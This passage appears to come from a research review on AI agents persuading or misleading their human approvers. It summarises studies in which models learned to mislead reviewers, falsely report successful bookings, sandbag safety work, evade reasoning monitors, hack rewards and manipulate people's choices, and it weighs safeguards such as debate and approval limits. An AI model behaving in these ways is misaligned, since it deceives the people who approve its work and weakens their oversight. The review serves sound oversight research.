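Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training affects both approval and accuracy. They used two language models that are small and old by current standards. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. People judged whether each output was correct without knowing whether the model produced it before or after training. The story answers were judged by 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question. The programs were judged by 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

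| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preference ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

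The models' actual accuracy barely increased. Reviewers spent slightly longer on programs written after the model was trained (558 seconds, up from 540), so carelessness does not explain their mistakes. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and reviewers were misled far less often.

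Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only the version with general preference ratings and did not repeat the study with human reviewers. The software had also cut about 30% of the programming problems, but they doubt that this explains most of the programming result.

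Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that shortened inputs are common in such training. They say they withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time cannot check long sources either.

In the story experiments, the reward model had no access to the story, so its scores could not depend on whether an answer was right. By the selection formula, almost any gain in score therefore had to come from how the answer looked. This makes the experiments reasonable evidence about feedback from people who cannot check the work, but poor evidence about human feedback in general. People who rate an agent after seeing only its own summary of what it did cannot check the work either.

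### Ratings from users

The challengers do not dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading output, and Carroll had co-written a paper in which it did, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel.

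In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rated encouragement highly, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the susceptible users. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the change.

The remedies only partly worked. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This ended the false reports of successful bookings, but the chatbot then steered users away from booking, which is harder to notice. They also mixed in ordinary safety training, which did little to reduce the harmful advice but made the chatbot look better on the standard tests.

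The researchers used only simulated users and designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from such ratings, not how often real users give them. A milder version has occurred in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites the company's explanation that training had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

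### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user when it should not. Shapira and colleagues work out when training on ratings increases it. In their analysis, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A behaviour becomes more common if it is positively correlated with this multiplier among the model's answers before this training.

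For example, suppose an agent endorses a manager's mistaken figure 20% of the time, and endorsing it earns 1 more unit of reward than correcting it. Training with β = 1 raises the share to 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. If the agent had started at 1%, training with β = 2 would raise the share to about 7%. This training amplifies a tendency the model already has, and a model that is confident in the right answer has little of that tendency. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

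Whether agreement earns more reward depends on the raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference was harmless because it appeared where the user was right. But when users made unsound moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and −2.3 among annotators whom another project had recruited in five countries to capture diverse values.

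Other stages of training can also make a model sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of their training, using three measures of sycophancy. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, they already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 2 points during preference training and by another 12 in the next stage, which rewards answers that software can verify. A developer who stops using human ratings may therefore still get a sycophantic agent.

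In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models defer to claims in a question even before any training as assistants, and defer more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But they found that the tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects comes largely from later training. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models with no assistant training abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. The results may differ because Yao and colleagues sent a bare objection ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."), whereas Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with justifications and citations.

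Both studies used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their percentages may not hold for the leading commercial models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An agent that stores notes about its approver may read similar information each time it drafts a proposal.

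Sycophancy makes it harder for an approver to test a proposal by challenging it. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, most trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones when the objection named another answer. If the manager objects that $50,000 should be enough and the agent immediately agrees, she learns little about the boiler. A sycophantic agent does steer her less in one way, because its draft follows her opinion instead of pulling her toward $80,000. But it also fails to correct her when she is wrong, and its agreement can earn it trust it does not deserve.

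### Approval for each step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train on approval that removes one incentive to mislead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits each step with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn early steps that make its later work easier to approve. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits each step only with its own immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The overseer has to make that judgment without seeing what the step leads to.

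Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. A reviewer gives any valid set of tests a score of 1, and the program's score is the fraction of tests it passes, which is 0.6 for thorough tests and 1 for trivial ones. Ordinary training rewards the total, so it favours trivial tests, which earn 2.0, over thorough ones, which earn 1.6. Under MONA, the program's score doesn't count towards the reward for writing the tests, so both sets earn 1. If the reviewer thinks thorough tests will be more useful and gives them 1.1, the agent learns to write thorough tests.

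Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and the third used a simple simulated grid.

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program | Trivial tests and high reward, but poor programs | Lower reward, but better programs on hidden tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | The summary's tone secretly conveyed nationality | Nationality did not affect decisions |
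| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | The agent blocked the camera and collected the reward twice | The agent pushed in one block |

The loan task also shows a drawback of MONA. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and ordinary training scored higher by cheating. Nobody should want the extra score in this case, but MONA would also prevent an agent from learning a good strategy that its overseer did not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. In 2025, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the day, because they thought the harm from ordinary training was still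 limited.

The method also depends on approval not being based on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the approval for a summary came from running a fixed copy of the model and checking the resulting loan decision. The agent soon learned again to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

MONA would remove a proposal-only agent's reward for making its later proposals harder to refuse. For example, the agent would gain nothing by letting a maintenance contract run down so that the manager is more likely to approve its next draft. It would still gain by making the current draft look better than it is, because a proposal is a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot fix sycophancy or any other fault that is rewarded within a single step.

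### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down how their models should influence people. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI says in a summary of the Spec that its models should help users make their own best decisions, partly by "avoiding steering users with an agenda". Most of the guidelines are defaults that users and the companies building on the model can override. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rule against sycophancy is at the user level, below the platform and developer levels.

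Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on general principles. Under it, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and respect their right to reach their own conclusions. If Claude would be unwilling to disclose how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign of manipulation.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) treats harmful manipulation as a risk to assess, and defines it as a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". This is a dangerous capability to look for in a model, whereas the other two documents describe how a model should behave in a conversation.

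These rules apply better to deliberate influence than to a slant acquired in training. If an agent drafts an $80,000 budget because its training ignored costs, it may have no hidden agenda and nothing to disclose, and it can give honest reasons for every item. A single inflated budget is also far from manipulation at scale, but if a million managers each raised a $50,000 budget by the usual 39% of the distance to such a draft, they would spend an extra $11.7 billion in total.

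Developers have begun to measure how well models follow written rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of such tests for OpenAI's Model Spec. These tests can catch an answer that breaks a rule, but not a tendency to favor some acceptable budgets over others.

Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, described earlier, is indirect evidence because the models promoted sponsored books when the researchers set them up to do so. The agenda was the simulated seller's. OpenAI lets companies customise its models within limits, so a rule that restrains a model's own agenda may do little to limit the agenda of the company that deploys it.

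Rewarding a model for good values can also make it agree with users when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated grader favour flattery. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with grading instructions that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising the values produced 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. Emphasising randomly chosen values increased such agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so the wording of each instruction matters. Before training on such instructions, a developer can have the grader score answers to users who are plainly mistaken and check whether the answers that correct them score higher.

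## Whether a persuasive or deceptive agent can act through its approvers

An agent that acquired a slant in training can steer an approver without trying to. A more worrying possibility is that an agent deliberately gets people to approve things they would refuse if they understood them. It could then use its approvers to do what its own permissions forbid.

An agent can act through its approver only if it tries to influence her, the attempt changes her decision, she has the power to put the proposal into effect, and nobody else can stop it. An agent "tries" in this sense if it chooses its words for their effect on her decision rather than for their accuracy, whether or not it wants anything the way a person does.

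The chance of harm is the product of four numbers. Suppose an agent tries on 1 proposal in 1,000, an attempt raises the chance of approval by 30 percentage points, half of these approvals are within the approver's power, and other safeguards miss one harmful action in five. The added chance of a harmful action is then

0.001 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.00003,

or 3 per 100,000 proposals. If any of the numbers is zero, so is the result, and a company can protect itself by making just one of them very small. But the calculation assumes that the agent picks its moments at random. An agent that tried equally often, but only when the approver had full power and nobody else was checking, would succeed 30 times per 100,000 proposals.

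### Whether agents try

Most experiments on AI persuasion don't measure how often a model would try to persuade people unprompted, because the researchers told it to. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the instructions even allowed the AI to lie. Such experiments measure what a model can do for a developer or company with an agenda.

A common objection is that current models rarely try to manipulate anyone unless told to. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) expect the leading models to have an extremely low default tendency to manipulate. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model could evade software that monitors its reasoning, but the evidence came largely from tests that instructed it to do so. Overall, the model was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

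Agents sometimes give misleading reports about their own work. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models on 477 task variants that put the agent under pressure, each matched with a version without pressure. It compared the agents' reports with records of what they had done. Rates of deception varied substantially between models. Some agents reported finishing work that had failed, and others left out limitations they knew about. Deceptive reports clustered in cases where someone in authority had given the agent a directive or where a tool or file was corrupted. The agents may have aimed only to appear successful, but an approver who believes a false report can make the same mistake whatever the agent's motive.

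More serious cases have also occurred. In July 2026, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried and failed to persuade a software maintainer to accept harmful code, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety work without saying so.

Developers have therefore tested the objection in part. Unprompted attempts happen, but nobody has a good estimate of how often in ordinary use. Rare behaviour is also hard to rule out. If an agent makes no attempt in 1,000 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 300 attempts per 100,000 proposals.

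### How persuasive models are

There is much stronger evidence that models can change people's opinions when told to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders could win cash prizes, and they included elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

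| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI shifted opinions by about 13 or 14 points. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Earlier comparisons were less one-sided. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results varied widely, largely because contexts differed.

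The AI seems to out-persuade the coached debaters because it supplies more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the debaters. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

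This is a reason to limit how much an agent can write in support of a proposal. A manager can check three reasons for an $80,000 budget, but if she gets 37, she has to take most on trust. However, the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about public policy and did not test whether shorter arguments lead to better decisions.

When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about lasting changes in political opinion, but less so about approvals, because a manager who changes her mind months after signing a contract cannot take it back.

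### From opinions to actions

An approval is an action, and changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured changes in both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI that urged them to sign a real petition, which required entering their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

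The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the two effects had almost no correlation (0.05). In the second, an AI that focused on information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures (up 16.2 points). An AI that could combine several strategies got the most signatures (up 23.7 points). Limiting the number of claims in a proposal may therefore do more to protect an approver's opinion than to protect her decision.

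The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but it got signatures mainly from people who did. If approvals work the same way, the easiest manager to persuade to sign is one who already likes the idea of a new boiler and has been putting off the decision. An agent could get her signature without changing her opinions, so surveying them before and after would show no effect.

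In the debater study's fourth experiment, an AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. Neither effect was still detectable when participants were offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

These are low-stakes actions. An approver may be more careful with $80,000 than with a pound or a signature, though the $80,000 is her employer's. The participants were also paid to talk to the AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would do so for as long in everyday life. An approver is paid to consider the agent's case too, but people typically spend well under a minute on a permission prompt. The persuasion results therefore apply better to a plan she discusses with the agent than to a prompt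 she quickly approves.

### Advice that left donations unchanged

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) provides the best evidence against a strong effect on actions. The researchers asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some people first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

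| Adviser | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90–£29.70 |
| Another person | £28.30 | £24.50–£32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20–£34.50 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it wrote about eight times as much, but those it advised gave no more than people who had no advice. Based on the published figures, the AI's effect was between a drop of about £10 and a rise of about £1. As a share of the money, that rules out an increase anywhere near as large as the one in the Save the Children experiment.

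The AI did not push its own answer either. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it named a sum 64% of the time, and those sums averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think that the AI accommodated the user's perspective. This suggests that a model's own preference does not always steer the person it advises.

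The null result is weaker evidence about an agent that is trying to persuade. This AI was instructed to advise people, not to raise donations, and it affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Its suggestions were also close to what people gave anyway. With the usual weight of advice of 0.39, they would have raised the average donation by only about £1.60 (0.64 × 0.39 × £6.30), too little for a study of this size to detect. The result is therefore compatible with people giving the AI's advice the usual weight.

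A proposal-only agent often drafts before it hears the approver's view, and in that respect it is more like the model that answered alone than the one that discussed the decision. A company could test whether discussion moves a draft toward the approver's view by having an agent draft the same budget with and without first talking to the manager. But if the draft does move toward her figure, the agent may just be deferring to her mistakes.

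### Advisers with hidden aims

In the experiments closest to a deceptive proposer, the AI hides its aim from the person it advises. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money, such as what to buy, or about emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options before and after talking to an AI. One version tried to help them, another had a hidden aim to steer them toward a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics.

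| | Helpful AI | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, money | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, so the hidden aim added between 27 and 33 percentage points. The tactics roughly doubled the share of people who mentioned a hidden motive in the financial decisions, but did not increase harmful choices. More than three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative AI still found it helpful. However, participants lost nothing by choosing badly, and people may take more care when they have something to lose.

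*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 888 people answered ten two-choice questions and earned more for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. These partners argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. The quiz takers knew that their partner's input might not be helpful.

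People who worked alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Those paired with Claude got 82.4% right when it argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects in both directions (78.0% and 62.4%). Claude's two effects nearly cancel out in the average (about 69%), so a company that tracked only overall accuracy could miss both.

The AI's aim was hidden in both experiments, but people could still judge its arguments. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how much a false explanation adds to the effect of a wrong verdict. They had 589 people rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise their ratings. A wrong verdict without an explanation raised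 belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A false explanation increased these shifts by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively.

False explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because people who already lean toward the truth have further to move when an explanation argues against it. GPT-3, an old model, wrote the explanations, and current models can presumably write more convincing false ones. But people were less likely to believe a false headline when a false explanation did not logically support the AI's verdict. An approver could therefore ask whether the agent's reasons, if true, would justify the proposal. That check is quick, but it cannot catch a valid argument from false facts.

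### Whether people notice

Another objection is that persuasion gives itself away. Researchers have tested this one fairly well, and the results support it only in part.

People are poor at identifying a deceptive AI even when they are looking for one. In *RogueAI* (2026), a game about situations such as an email breach, players questioned AI agents to identify which one was deceiving them. They were right in 235 of 415 sessions (56.6%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Asking more questions did not clearly help. In the debater study, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

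In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, described earlier, only 22.3% of people reported any bias when the AI openly pushed sponsored books, but 80.1% of the books those people named were sponsored. When the AI also hid its intent, 14.6% reported a bias, and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored. Most people therefore missed the bias because they did not suspect anything, not because they could not work out what the AI was promoting.

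Hiding the intent also roughly halved the AI's effect on choices, from 41 percentage points above chance to 21. An agent that avoids suspicion therefore has less influence, but its effect is still large and few people notice it.

Approvers also have longer to learn from experience with an agent than someone choosing a single book. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, measured by how often people chose the answer it argued for, and lost about one point with each question. The decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers. After people had firmly rejected a wrong answer it argued for, they followed it on 60.5% of later questions, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Liu and colleagues found no such drop for human persuaders.

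Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave people many chances to catch it. An agent that misleads an approver once in 1,000 proposals gives her very few, and its 999 honest proposals give her reasons to trust it. Suspicion protects people best against an agent that deceives often, while checking the agent's past claims against what later happened helps more when deception is rare, since one proven lie can justify reviewing everything else it proposed.

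### Whether experts resist

A specialist who approves proposals in her own field knows more than the people in most of these experiments, who were members of the public answering questions online, so she would probably resist persuasion better. In the debater study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. That difference is small, and these figures don't measure how far the AI moved people in total.

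People who think they know a subject may be no harder to deceive. In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, those who rated their own knowledge of a headline highly were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation. The experiment did not test what they actually knew, so the result may reflect overconfidence. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were no less likely to be misled.

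Experience did not reliably protect the radiologists described earlier from planted errors, but they did not face an AI that argued back when they disagreed. An argument could make an expert more likely to give in, but it also gives her more statements to check against what she knows.

The objection that experts resist persuasion is plausible, but it is largely unproven because none of the persuasion experiments tested a deceptive AI on specialists making decisions in their own field. In Levy and colleagues' small survey, eight researchers disagreed about which ways of persuading people most threaten human control of AI, largely because they disagreed about how well persuasion would work.

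### What the approver has the power to do

An approver's signature takes effect immediately, so she is a more useful target than someone whose opinion matters only when combined with many others. She is also easier to protect, because a company can limit what her signature authorizes. If a manager can approve at most $60,000, the agent can't get an $80,000 budget through her alone, however persuasive it is. The limit has to apply to the total she approves, or the agent could get the same $80,000 through two proposals of $40,000.

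Such limits work even if nobody detects the deception, and they also guard against honest mistakes and bias from training. But they block good proposals too, so the company needs someone who can approve exceptions, and an agent could get around the limits by persuading that person.

Requests for more permission need more care than requests to approve a single action, because an agent that persuades its approver to stop reviewing a category of actions can then take any action in it unchecked. If an agent takes 500 actions of some kind in a month, a single "don't ask again" removes 500 decisions that month, and it still applies after the approver has forgotten the argument for it. Many users of coding agents grant such permissions without any persuasion, to avoid the prompts. None of the experiments described here measured how easily an agent could persuade someone to grant them. Until one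 does, a company could make these permissions expire after a few weeks, or allow only someone who doesn't work with the agent to grant them.

### Whether other reviewers would stop it

Organisations often require more than one person to approve important actions. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent's argument for a harmful proposal convinces 40% of reviewers. If two reviewers react independently, it convinces both only 16% of the time. But if both are in a hurry, and the same features of the text persuade everyone in a hurry, the figure could be close to 40%.

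The persuasion experiments all tested one person at a time, so they provide no evidence on which figure is more realistic. They do suggest that a second reviewer might fail, because if the AI's advantage comes from making more claims than a reader can check, two people who read the same long argument face the same problem. The second may also read less carefully because the first has already signed. Splitting the claims between them would at least double the number of claims checked.

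A second reviewer who sees the proposed action and the company's own records, but not the agent's argument, has no reason to share the first reviewer's mistake. She may still reject a good proposal because she hasn't seen the explanation for it. The two reviewers would then have to discuss why they disagree, and the first could repeat the agent's argument in her own words. If this persuades the second reviewer, the agent has influenced both of them, even though the second never read its argument.

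## What a second adviser or an independent check adds

A single agent decides what the manager reads about the boiler and which plans she can choose from. A second agent could point out the cheaper repair that the first left out. The second agent helps more if the two make different mistakes and favour different outcomes.

### Different errors and different aims

If a proposal goes ahead only when neither of two reviewers objects, and each misses 20% of bad proposals, the pair misses 4% if their mistakes are independent and still 20% if they miss the same ones. More generally, if each misses a share m and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the pair misses

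m² + ρm(1 − m).

If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12% of bad proposals, so the second reviewer catches less than half of what the first one misses. The second reviewer also blocks some good proposals. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of good proposals, together they reject 19%.

Adding more reviewers and taking a majority vote runs into the same limit. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses a standard formula for the variance of the voting error among K judges who are each wrong with probability ε:

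ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

As the number of judges K grows, the variance falls toward ρε(1 − ε) rather than zero. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges only halves the variance of a single judge. The best three-model jury in the study was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the leading models shared most of their mistakes.

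The agents' aims matter as much as their errors. Suppose two agents each draft a maintenance budget, both know that the manager wants 50, and she picks whichever draft is closer to that figure. If one agent favours high spending and the other low, each has to get closer to 50 than its rival, so both end up proposing 50. If both favour high spending and care only about the final budget, neither gains by undercutting the other, and she still gets almost 80. Two agents from different companies could easily share a slant if both learned it from similar ratings.

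### Advice from several AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again. People were right about 64% of the time before seeing any advice, and each AI was right 70% of the time.

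Getting advice from three AIs instead of one raised people's average accuracy on the income task from 70.6% to 73.7%, and their median accuracy on the dating task from 64% to 68%. It made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. If the AIs' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three AIs and 84% with five. But the AIs had all been trained on the same 500 cases, and people did not always follow the majority.

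How much people followed it depended on whether the AIs agreed. The table covers cases with three AIs in which the person's first answer differed from the answer most of the AIs gave.

| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous / split | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

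A single dissenting AI made people much better at resisting a wrong majority but much worse at accepting a right one, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the income task, people ended up right in 57% of these cases when the AIs were unanimous and 51% when they were split. The other two tasks showed no significant difference. The researchers did not assign the disagreements at random, so the split cases were probably harder.

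Following a unanimous panel is sensible if its members reached their answers separately, but not if they are copies of one agent, whose agreement is worth little more than a single opinion. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that anyone who can replicate an AI cheaply could use the copies to create an "artificial majority". A screen that shows "five of five agents agree" should therefore also show how many different models and sources of information the five agents use.

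### How a second AI dilutes the first

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play city managers who forecast figures such as the number of applications for a grant. The researchers set the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from the company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. When people saw only the company's AI, its fitted weight in their final forecasts was 0.65, and the weight on their own first forecast was 0.35. When they saw both AIs, the weight was 0.37 on the company's AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and still 0.35 on their own first forecast.

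With the second AI added, people therefore seem to have relied less on the first AI rather than less on their own forecasts. The comparison is rough because the forecasting tasks differed and everyone saw them in the same order. The weight of 0.65 is also high partly because the method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the person's forecast. The ordinary average for the company's AI alone was 0.38, close to the usual 0.39.

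At the fitted weights, a manager who starts at 50 and reads a draft of 80 ends at 69.5. If a second AI recommends 50, she ends at

0.35 × 50 + 0.37 × 80 + 0.28 × 50 = 61.1.

If the second AI also recommends 80, she is back at 69.5.

An agent that can predict the second AI's figure can offset it. To bring the manager back to 69.5 when the second AI recommends 50, the agent would have to draft about 103 instead of 80. Liu and Sinchaisri show that an adviser who knows the weights misses its target only when it is unsure whether the person will consult the second AI. At the fitted weights, the miss is largest when the person consults the second AI about 58% of the time, and even then it is typically only about 16% of the gap between the adviser's target and the second AI's figure. A second AI whose advice the agent cannot predict protects the manager better.

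Offsetting can also be benign, since the adviser may be steering people toward the truth. In the experiment, final forecasts had a lower average error when company advice cancelled out the personal AI's error (24.9, compared with 30.3), though the difference could be due to chance.

Many people never ask for a second opinion if it takes effort. When participants had to type a short code to see the personal AI's advice, 20 of the 69 never saw it in ten rounds. People saw the advice in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Some tried but ran out of time. A company that wants approvers to use a second opinion should show it on the screen by default.

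### One advocate or two opponents

When two advisers make different recommendations, the approver has to work out why they differ. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed "debate", in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. Each AI has a reason to point out what the other omits or gets wrong. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

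*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on questions about stories they could not read. The AIs arguing for answers could read the stories and show the judges quotations that software had verified. AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after hearing one advocate and 48% with no help. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, these judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single advocate.

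*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and science, again with AI judges. On every task, judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single advocate. Compared with no help, debate gave a clear advantage only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

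Kenton and colleagues also examined cases in which the AI defended the answer it would have chosen itself, as a proposal-only agent does. A single advocate convinced the judges about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, the judges rejected wrong choices much more often but also accepted right ones somewhat less often.

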